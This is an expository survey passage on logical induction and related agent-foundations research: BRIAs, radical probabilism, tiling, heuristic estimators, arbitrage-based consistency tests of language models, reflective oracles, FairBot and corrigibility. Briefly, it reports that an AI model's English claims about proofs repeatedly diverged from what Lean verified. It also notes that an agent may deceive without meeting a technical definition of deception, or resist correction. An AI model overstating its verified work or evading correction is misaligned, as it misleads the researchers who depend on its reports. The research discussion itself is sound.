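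The theory allows a wider range of behavior in games. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, including cooperation on almost every round. This doesn't depend on threats of later punishment, since the agents care only about the current reward. In the proof, both players defect on the rare rounds when one of them tests defection. Each test therefore yields only 0.2, and the agent testing a hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 soon rejects it.

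That timing looks rather contrived. If the tests were independent of what the opponent does, defection would yield a reward of nearly 1 and cooperation would collapse, as it does for Garrabrant's exploring agent. The theorem also allows two BRIAs to defect on almost every round, so it shows that such agents can cooperate but gives no reason to expect that they will.

Theories of learning usually require an agent to have low regret, which is the reward it missed by not choosing differently. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this requirement can favour bad behaviour. In one of their examples, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes the second earns only 1/4 but has no regret.

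Their criterion also has drawbacks. It concerns only long-run averages, and learning may be extremely slow. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10⁴⁰ rounds to accumulate one unit of wealth from its allowance alone. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that promises the maximum reward for a terrible action, because the hypothesis's record has to fall without limit and each test can lower it by at most 1. This is acceptable when the worst reward is zero and the next round starts afresh, but not when a mistake can be fatal.

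A BRIA doesn't need to satisfy the logical induction criterion. It doesn't assign prices to sentences, and whether one could add a coherence requirement is an open question. The authors borrowed the general form from logical induction, in which efficient competitors lose influence when they turn out to be wrong. They conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could serve as the basis of a BRIA.

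### Which Bayesian rules survive

Some later work asks what the criterion implies about changing one's mind. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) explains logical induction through the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who began to question the standard account of learning in the 1950s. Demski breaks that account into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent may have different beliefs at different times.
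2. At any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give it a reason to change them.
4. Once it observes something, it gives that a probability of 1.
5. When it observes A, its conditional probabilities given A stay the same.

Together, the last three assumptions mean that every change of belief is a Bayesian update, in which the new probability of B is the old probability of B given A. Jeffrey kept the first two and dropped these three. Logical induction also drops them, and it weakens the second assumption so that it holds exactly only in the limit.

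The Dutch book argument for Bayesian updates assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. Demski objects that anyone can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more than they do. The Dutch book argument shows only that agents who can predict their own updates should make them Bayesian.

Jeffrey's best-known alternative drops the fourth assumption and keeps the fifth. If an agent comes to give A a probability of c, then

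new P(B) = c · P(B given A) + (1 − c) · P(B given not A).

Suppose a quick test makes someone 95% sure that a large number is prime, and she thinks a code based on it is 80% likely to be safe if the number is prime and 20% likely if not. Her confidence in the code becomes 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%, or 77%. Further thought may also change her mind about the 80% and the 20%, which logical induction allows but this formula doesn't. Demski says that such free updates would have interested him little without logical uncertainty, where people change their minds because they have finished a calculation rather than seen anything new.

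In exchange, a logical inductor must meet requirements that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that a fair coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens infinitely often, she gives each theory 50%, and the next toss moves one of them to 67%. Her beliefs never settle, and a trader who buys low and sells high could exploit them. She can blame this on having left out the true theory, but Demski answers that a reasoner inside the world can never be sure of having included it, because the world is too large to fit in her head. Logical inductors converge and become calibrated without assuming that the true theory is included.

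One commenter pointed out that any change of belief counts as a Bayesian update if suitable evidence is invented for it afterwards. Demski agrees, but notes that inventing the evidence requires knowing the new beliefs first. A logical inductor finds its new prices by searching for a fixed point.

Jeffrey's philosophy predates the criterion by decades and doesn't depend on it, but Demski's own arguments for convergence and calibration do, because the traders in them risk a loss and so don't make a classical Dutch book. He also admits that he has no new practical tools, although he had hoped for some, such as a version of information theory for beliefs that change with thought.

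### Trusting a successor

A reasoner of this kind trusts the beliefs it will reach by continuing its own process of reasoning, but not necessarily beliefs it comes to hold in other ways, such as by taking a pill that rearranges them (Demski's example). It also need not trust another reasoner's process, however rational. Two logical inductors may disagree forever about an undecided sentence, and neither has any reason to defer to the other. The self-trust theorem covers only a market's own later prices, so an agent that builds a different successor needs other grounds for trusting it.

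Researchers call it *tiling* when an agent's properties carry over to its successors. Early work on tiling used agents that act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem limited what these agents could show. The theorem says that a formal system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. Such an agent therefore can't show in general that a successor's proofs of safety are reliable. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) avoids this problem in a simple case by having the agent prove that there will be safety proofs later, instead of proving safety directly. The argument doesn't use the logical induction criterion or its vocabulary. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that proof-based agents either find a proof within their budget or fail, and presents logical induction as one way to assign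 intermediate probabilities.

Agents that work with probabilities avoid Löb's obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for several updateless agents that maximize expected reward. One theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the assumption of logical omniscience by using a logical inductor for the agent's probabilities and a BRIA for its choices. The estimated advantage of modifying itself then averages out to zero over time. This work does need the logical induction criterion, but it also assumes that average rewards match the true value of each combination of actions, and makes further assumptions about how choices in different situations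 are related. Without these assumptions, the agent must explore to guarantee the best outcome, which brings the dangers that Garrabrant described.

Engineers can check a system's changes to itself without any of this theory. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) applies repeated statistical tests to proposed updates, in order to control how often an agent accepts a bad one. This gives a usable guarantee for whatever the tests measure.

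A more general account of trust comes from Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, who ask when a person should let an AI system decide. The person *totally trusts* the system if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X, given that the system's expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the person's own expectation. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this holds exactly when the person would be willing to hand over every possible decision, provided that both want the same things. Suppose a person thinks two states of the world equally likely, and must bet a dollar at even odds on one of them. She expects to gain nothing by choosing herself. If the system would give the true state 80% in one case and 90% in the other, it always picks the winning side, and delegation gains her a dollar. If the system has different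 values, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, although handing over particular kinds of decision may still be sensible. Herrmann and colleagues assume Bayesian agents throughout and don't use logical induction.

Total trust closely resembles the self-trust theorem, with a person and a machine in place of a market's earlier and later prices. In 2026 Anson Berns and a collaborator set out to extend the theory to logical inductors. They use logical induction to model both AI systems that improve over time and human progress in science and philosophy, and ask when people would be justified in trusting the AI. The answer might indicate when a self-improving AI would remain trustworthy, or how people should give it feedback on moral questions they are unsure about. The project needs the criterion itself because it concerns what logical inductors would believe about one another.

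The two researchers did most of the mathematics over two months with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, which they asked to verify everything in the proof-checking language Lean. The translation gave them a formal test of trustworthiness, which they applied to specific proposals. Berns concentrated on negative results and the collaborator on positive ones. When they released their notes and conversations, the collaborator had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. The pair had several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified, and the collaborator expected more. A Lean proof establishes its formal statement, but it remained uncertain whether those statements were the intended ones and whether the mathematical model resembles real science or AI development.

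The collaborator also listed gaps in the model. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and can't commit to policies in advance, so both of Garrabrant's obstacles remain. The model doesn't account for predictions that come true because somebody believes them. It also covers only whether people are rewarding the right behaviour, not whether the AI's goals come to match what they reward.

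## Later work on forecasting and on testing language models

LIA was never meant for practical use, but Garrabrant and colleagues thought that a much cruder version might be useful. They proposed choosing a narrow domain, collecting some traders that run in constant or linear time, and using gradient descent, which improves a guess by many small adjustments, to find prices at which the traders nearly balance. The experiment would test whether such a market learns to respect logical patterns in practice. One reason for hope was that practical methods that pool the advice of many predictors, as Solomonoff's ideal but uncomputable predictor does, often forecast well.

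Nobody seems to have published that experiment. At least one working program exists, monasticacademy's *Logical induction in Python*, which accompanies an article Alex Flint posted on the discussion site LessWrong. It implements the 2016 algorithm and puts simplicity before efficiency. In its toy example, after the first update, the program prices "the sky is blue" at a dollar and "the sky is blue | the sky is green" at zero. If the bar means "or", as it does in most programming languages, these prices are incoherent. The criterion allows incoherent prices early on, but an example this small can't show whether they would improve later.

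The closest substitute is a 2026 experiment in which simple traders bet against small language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is one of a series of tests that draw more on de Finetti's work than on logical induction. The work that follows most directly from the 2016 paper is purely theoretical.

### Models that describe only part of the world

A Bayesian forecaster can go badly wrong if the true process is not among its hypotheses, as Demski's fair-coin example showed. The true process is usually too complicated to include, but it may have some simple features. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) shows how a forecaster can learn those features and leave the rest unspecified.

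An ordinary model is a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of such distributions, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. In one of Kosoy's examples, every second bit in a stream repeats the one before it. The incomplete model contains every distribution with this property, whatever probabilities it gives the other bits. Another example has three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 10%, as happens when a faulty sensor gives a completely random reading 30% of the time, whatever it is measuring.

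The forecaster learns by facing gamblers, who may place any bet that is fair according to the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose it gives the first of the three readings a 4% chance. A gambler who believes the incomplete model buys a one-dollar share in that reading for 4 cents. The share is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the set, so the gambler expects to gain at least 6 cents without knowing which distribution is right. Such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside the set, because of a theorem from geometry that a flat surface separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here that surface corresponds to a bet with an expected gain of zero under the forecast and a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set.

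The forecaster sets its probabilities much as LIA sets prices, so each gambler can win only a limited amount. If an incomplete model were true and the forecasts kept straying from it, its gamblers would almost surely win without limit, contradicting that limit on winnings. Kosoy concludes that for any list of incomplete models, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to every true model on the list. In the example with the bits, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that each second bit will repeat the one before, even if an opponent who sees the forecasts chooses all the other bits.

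Kosoy presents the method as a generalization of logical inductors and also credits defensive forecasting. Kosoy calls the market a "forecaster" and the traders "gamblers". The observations are random events instead of theorems. The gamblers have no limit on their computing time, and Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster exists without giving a practical program for it, so the method drops the part of the original definition that dealt with limited reasoners.

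An agent needs more than a forecast of this kind to make decisions. If it knows only that every second bit repeats, it has no particular probability for the bits in between, so it can't calculate the expected reward of betting on them. In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed a decision theory for such agents called *infra-Bayesianism*. The agent calculates each policy's expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result. It will bet on the repeated bits and decline even-odds bets on the others.

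Learning is harder in this theory. If an agent simply updates every distribution in the set on each observation, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to make, because the distribution that was worst before the observation may not be the worst after it. Kosoy and Appel's agents avoid this by also tracking the reward they would have expected in the cases that did not happen. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the 2017 paper's convex sets but not its gamblers, so it derives from logical induction only indirectly.

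### Estimates from arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, tried to handle logical uncertainty without a market. In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu start from the observation that mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

For example, how often are N and N + 2 both prime when N has about a hundred digits? Each is prime with probability about 1/230, so treating them as independent gives a first estimate of 1/230 × 1/230, or about 1 in 53,000. But if N is odd, so is N + 2, and accounting for this doubles the estimate. The chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, rather than the 4/9 that independence would give, so the estimate then falls by a quarter. Larger primes change the estimate less and less, and it settles at about 1.32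 times the first one.

Christiano and his co-authors defined a *heuristic estimator* as a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments about it, and returns a numerical estimate. They listed properties that a good estimator should have, and acknowledged that no known candidate had them all.

A logical inductor learns from results, since traders that predict well gain influence however they make their predictions. A heuristic estimator's answer depends only on the arguments it receives, not on a track record built up over days. A new argument can therefore change the answer immediately, even if nobody has ever settled a similar question.

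ARC wanted this because it hopes to predict what a neural network will do from an argument about the network's internal workings. Such an argument might give the probability of a disastrous output that is too rare to appear in any test, or reveal that a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. A track record is little help in predicting an event that has never happened, and a market price doesn't include the reasons behind it.

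Two papers from 2024 took the program further. Christiano and several colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They reasoned that if the arguments it already has imply that its estimate is too low, it should have given a higher one. Logical inductors have a similar property over time, because today's price approaches the market's expectation of tomorrow's. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from the model's internal values, which is more like a heuristic argument, worked better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than either.

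Heuristic estimators were developed separately from the logical induction criterion, although the two groups knew each other's work. Christiano proposed his own weaker form of coherence in 2014, and Garrabrant and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper.

### Scoring a forecaster by an arbitrageur's profit

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts. It may take years to find out whether a forecast was good, but inconsistencies between forecasts can be detected immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits differences between prices, could guarantee by betting against the model.

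If prices were fixed, the arbitrageur could repeat a winning bet forever, so every inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

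Suppose a model gives 70% to a claim and 40% to a paraphrase of it. The arbitrageur's best move is to bring both prices to 55.5 cents. If the claim is true, the arbitrageur loses 23.2 cents on the first wording and gains 32.7 on the second. If it is false, the arbitrageur gains 39.4 cents on the first and loses 29.9 on the second. The profit is about 9.5 cents either way, and this is the model's score for the pair. The measure penalizes an error of the same size more when forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for a claim and its negation cost the model 1 cent, while forecasts of 89% and 1% cost it nearly 6, though both pairs miss a total of 100% by 10 points.

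Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to 242 questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 they generated from news articles. Some checks combine two questions with "and" or "or", and others involve conditional probabilities. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, and asked each question separately. One of these reasoning models, o1-mini, exceeded the 1-cent threshold on more than half of the pairs of a claim and its negation.

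They then compared these scores with the models' *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure, which compares each inconsistency with what random sampling error would produce, correlated more strongly with inaccuracy, at 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations varied a lot between individual checks. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest, at 0.92 and 0.71, but the check on negation had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

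Some of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below those for the arbitrageur's profit. The sample of models was small and excluded any that forecast worse than a constant answer of 50%, which passes several of the checks perfectly.

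Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran a larger test on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each of 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges give only 14 possible events, so a computer can find the arbitrageur's best combination of bets exactly. The arbitrageur trades at fixed prices and may buy and sell no more than one share in total.

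In one case the model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The arbitrageur buys a third of a share in each of the first two events and sells a third of a share in the combined one, which guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, but they ranked the models in much the same order as the profits did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 figures, though it concerns only stock returns, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

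The results depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Adding an irrelevant note, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst such note increased the profit about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the profit almost vanished. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, since its checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event, which a model can consider together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) extends the tests to different descriptions of the same event and to chains of six nested events.

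None of this work derives from logical induction. Paleka and colleagues start from the classical Dutch book argument and Robin Hanson's work on market makers, Andrews and Sarkar start from de Finetti's theorem, and neither paper cites the 2016 paper on logical induction. Their arbitrageur is de Finetti's bookmaker, who knows all the logical relations because the researchers built them into the questions. The bookmaker looks at one set of forecasts and must make a profit in every possible outcome. The tests therefore can't detect when a model's forecasts are consistent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

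### Does consistency make forecasts better?

The arbitrageur's profit is also the amount by which the corrected forecasts are guaranteed to beat the original ones in total score under a logarithmic scoring rule. This suggests an easy way to improve a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model a question and some related ones, finds the arbitrageur's preferred prices, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The program made the answers more consistent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

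The guarantee applies to the two forecasts together, so one of them can get worse. In the paraphrase example, moving from 70% to 55.5% makes the first forecast worse if the claim is true, and the improvement in the second makes up for it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a program that returns only the first answer. Arbitrage also doesn't depend on which forecast was better reasoned. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that examines the model's written reasoning on a cluster of related questions before reconciling the answers. The method improved both consistency and accuracy.

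Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes well. The model's violations of the arbitrage checks fell, although the training did not target them.

### Training a model against simple traders

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, comes closest to the experiment that the 2016 paper proposed, and credits logical induction for the intuition of bounded traders. These traders have a simpler bound, since each may bet on at most k logically related claims. For a fixed k, a program can check all such bets in polynomial time, whereas checking whether a long list of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in general.

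Most of the training used pairs, either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two formats, such as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect trouble with the second kind. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text assert some claim and half deny it, and their style partly predicts which they do. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give the claim 60% in one style and 40% in the other. A trader can buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 and keep the difference. More text of the same kind would not close the gap, because the model is correctly predicting what each sort of author would write.

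Dragonevskiy had committed to closing the project if the median profit was below 5 cents per share traded in every model, and in the first measurements it was at most 2.4 cents in all four. But bets across formats earned an average of 15 cents against the smallest model and 6 cents against the largest, so the work continued, with new success criteria fixed before each experiment.

The first training run penalized a small model for the profit of the best available trader, while also teaching it facts. The inconsistencies on negation almost disappeared, but in two of four runs the model's probabilities stopped tracking the truth. The model could deny the traders a profit by answering 50% to everything, or by being confident, consistent and wrong. A logical inductor can't do this indefinitely, because some of its traders bet on the claims themselves and are paid when proofs settle them. Dragonevskiy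 added a similar penalty, for squared error on claims whose truth was known. The figures below are profits in cents per share traded, on claims not seen in training.

| Training | Claim and negation (median) | Same claim in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Facts only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Facts and squared-error penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Facts, squared-error penalty and traders | 0.15 | 4.1 |

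All of the improvement across formats came from the traders. On negation, the squared-error penalty alone cut the profit by more than half compared with training on facts only, and the traders removed nearly all of the rest. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained on facts only. The model also became more consistent about chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C", even though no trader had bet on such chains during training. In a further experiment, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets among decoys, and it learned to put 75% of its budget on them, up from about half.

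The method was less stable on a model about five times as large, where accuracy on facts fell to roughly chance in one run in four. Low profits against that model were also a poor sign of good reasoning, because the model gave nearly every claim a probability close to zero or one. Such probabilities can be very consistent without being well calibrated.

These results answer part of the 2016 question. Simple traders can train a model to follow some logical patterns, provided that something else ties its answers to the truth. But the logical relations were known from the start, and the model did not have to predict results before a stream of proofs established them. It is still an open question whether a market of simple traders would learn a mathematical regularity before anyone proved it.

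## Whether it is the clearest definition agent foundations has produced

Ten years after the paper appeared, nobody uses a logical inductor for anything practical. The same is true of nearly everything else in agent foundations, so practical use is a poor way to compare the program's results with one another. It is more useful to ask which of them are finished definitions. Goldwasser and Micali's account of secure encryption suggests five tests:

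1. One can state the definition exactly, with no important term left to intuition.
2. Somebody has proved that something meets it.
3. It has consequences that nobody wrote into it.
4. It rejects candidates that had looked acceptable.
5. People outside the group that proposed it use it.

The encryption game passes all five tests, although its passing the second depends on an unproved assumption. The game's definition of security implies semantic security without referring to it, and basic RSA does not meet the definition.

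Logical induction passes the first four. The criterion is exact, LIA meets it, dozens of theorems follow from it, and it rejects a reasoner whose beliefs never change, even if those beliefs are coherent. None of this existed when Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how a reasoner that can't make every deduction could approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic, and what a satisfactory starting point for those probabilities would be. They wrote that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or even possible.

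The criterion answers the first of these questions well and the second only in part. Soares points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that Solomonoff induction and Demski's 2012 method both give probability zero to the axioms of Peano arithmetic taken together, because they treat infinitely many of those axioms as independent. A logical inductor avoids this, but two logical inductors can still converge to probabilities of 1% and 99% for the same undecided sentence.

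The fifth test is harder for the logical induction criterion to pass. Most of the people who have built on the criterion worked at MIRI or with its researchers, and the most similar betting tests for language models are based on de Finetti's work instead.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about what randomized programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. In the definition given in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), each question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If a program might run forever, the oracle treats it as if it had some definite probability of outputting 1, within the range its behavior allows.

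The oracle needs random answers to handle programs built to contradict it. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability exactly one half. A logical inductor does something very similar when it prices a sentence about its own price at about 50 cents.

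Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. No program can compute one, though a program can approach one by revising its answers forever. The definition also rules out every oracle whose answers are never random, as the contrary program shows. So the definition does about as well as logical induction on the first four tests, except that no program satisfies it.

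But reflective oracles don't address logical uncertainty. If a program prints 1 when the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and 0 otherwise, the oracle gives the program's output. Reflective oracles are for a different problem, in which several agents have to predict one another and each prediction depends on the others. A Bayesian agent needs the truth to be among its hypotheses, but when its world contains a second agent of the same kind, that agent is usually too complicated to be among them. If both agents use the same reflective oracle, their hypotheses can include agents that use it.

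Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, build on this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and call reflective oracles a "landmark" construction. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can learn that another agent behaves as it does and cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that all the agents must share one oracle, which nobody can compute, and that an agent may believe any departure from its present behavior would be disastrous and so never find out that it is wrong. Garrabrant's agent that never takes the $10 is stuck in much the same way. The paper does not cite "Logical Induction".

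Kusum's own result is about incomplete models like Kosoy's. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even that every second bit in a stream repeats the one before it. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle learns every partial rule of this kind that a program can state. On average, the number of forecasts that miss the rule by more than ε is at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²),

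where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that depends on how one encodes programs. If K + C is 100, the predictor misses by more than ten percentage points at most about 3,500 times on average. The logical induction criterion alone gives no such number, because it forgives any finite run of mistakes.

Logical induction has a minor role in this work. Kusum borrows the continuous indicator from Garrabrant and colleagues and compares their theorems on bias with a new one, in which the average error converges to zero. Their theorems guarantee convergence only if the truth about each sentence arrives soon enough, and otherwise guarantee only that the error keeps returning to zero. Kusum's predictor has an easier task because it receives each bit before predicting the next.

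### FairBot and finite factored sets

FairBot is a program for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can read the other's source code. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also made it hard for proof-based agents to trust their successors. Let φ be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove that if φ has a proof, then both programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate, so φ is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove φ, and both programs find their proofs and cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true claims about what the programs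 do.

This result is exact, and its consequence is more surprising than most theorems about logical inductors. However, it describes one program and does not give a standard for judging others. One can get a standard from it by requiring that a program be unexploitable and still cooperate with opponents written differently. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself meets the first requirement but not the second, because a single extra space in the opponent's code would make it defect.

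FairBot may search forever for a proof, so Andrew Critch devised a version that looks only at proofs up to some length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough. *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians, lists how large k must be as an open problem. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in the proof checker Lean 4, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The original FairBot theorem dates from 2014, two years before the logical induction criterion, and does not depend on it.

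Logical induction gets one paragraph in that part of the survey. Levine introduces it as "one answer" to the question of how confident an agent should be that its opponent will cooperate before anyone has found a proof. Mathematicians who read the survey will learn that the criterion exists, but the open problem Levine gives them to work on is about FairBot and the length of proofs.

Scott Garrabrant introduced *finite factored sets* in 2021 as an account of time and cause. The definition uses a finite set of possible worlds and a few questions about them, called factors, chosen so that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For example, two yes-or-no questions can describe four worlds, but no two questions can describe five in this way, because five is prime. One variable comes no later than another if every factor needed to work out the first is also needed to work out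 the second. The main theorem connects these relations with statistical independence, so data can sometimes show which variable came first. The definition does well on the first four tests, though it seems to have attracted less outside work than reflective oracles have.

### Functional decision theory and corrigibility

Under *functional decision theory*, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The agent should therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the theory depends on an exact account of logical counterfactuals, which it still lacks. Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2014 whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still described logical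 counterfactuals as not yet mathematically well defined. People who apply the theory to simple puzzles supply the missing part themselves, so it fails the first test.

A *corrigible* agent is one that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down, and has no incentive to deceive them about it. Corrigibility is closer to what people worry about than anything else on the list, and it has the least satisfactory definition. Soares and Fallenstein explain why the obvious attempts to define it fail. An agent that is unsure of its values may accept new information about them but resist changes to the way it handles the uncertainty. An agent that loses points for deception has a reason to find behavior that deceives people without meeting the technical definition. They were working on a toy version of the problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a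 button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press.

In comments that Soares reprinted in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for this kind of problem had failed completely. He still counted it as progress, because people who knew about the failure would not repeat the mistake. He may well be right, but researchers who want corrigibility still have no generally accepted definition of it.

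| | Exact statement | Something meets it | Unplanned consequences | Rejects plausible candidates | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Yes | Yes, a program | Many | Yes | Some |
| Reflective oracles | Yes | Yes, but nothing computable | Several | Yes | The most |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes, a program | Cooperation without copying | Only if made into a standard | Some |
| Finite factored sets | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes | Little |
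| Functional decision theory | No | Unclear | Only in worked puzzles | Yes, informally | Some |
| Corrigibility | No | Unclear | None proved | Yes, informally | As a goal |

Logical induction is the clearest definition agent foundations has produced in one sense: of the finished results, only it defines what it would mean for an arbitrary reasoner to do its job well. A reflective oracle is a device for agents to consult, and FairBot is a single agent. Reflective oracles do have a shorter definition and a better record outside MIRI, and FairBot is the easiest to explain completely. Logical induction and reflective oracles are both much clearer than functional decision theory and corrigibility.

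### What researchers and funders made of it

In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. They were good reasoning under logical uncertainty in the limit, choosing the best available action, learning about a world from inside it, identifying what an agent's goals refer to, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. When MIRI took questions from the public in October 2016, Soares said that logical induction "represents serious progress on two (maybe three)" of them (MIRI, 2016). The first problem is plainly one. The self-trust theorem makes the last a natural candidate, since a market's later prices come from more computation than its present ones. It would be hard to claim serious progress on choosing actions, given the obstacles Garrabrant described in 2017.

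By 2018 the claims were more modest. In that year's strategy update, Nate Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. He called this an interesting hint but not a full answer to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematical facts works.

The same update quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality. She said the result involved "only a moderate amount of math" and nothing of use to engineers, yet MIRI had been very excited about it and had checked "paranoidly" that it was not dangerous before releasing it. She said she would find MIRI's efforts mostly inane without the idea of deconfusion, but given that idea, she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem.

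Yudkowsky would not have counted the modest mathematics as a fault. In his 2016 comments, he expected usable safety techniques to have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain, and he took a difficult proof as a sign that researchers were still groping. The logical induction criterion fits that description fairly well, since it can be stated in one sentence once its terms are defined, and the existence proof rests on a standard fixed-point theorem. But Yudkowsky was describing techniques that could be adapted for a real AI, and nobody has adapted the criterion in that way.

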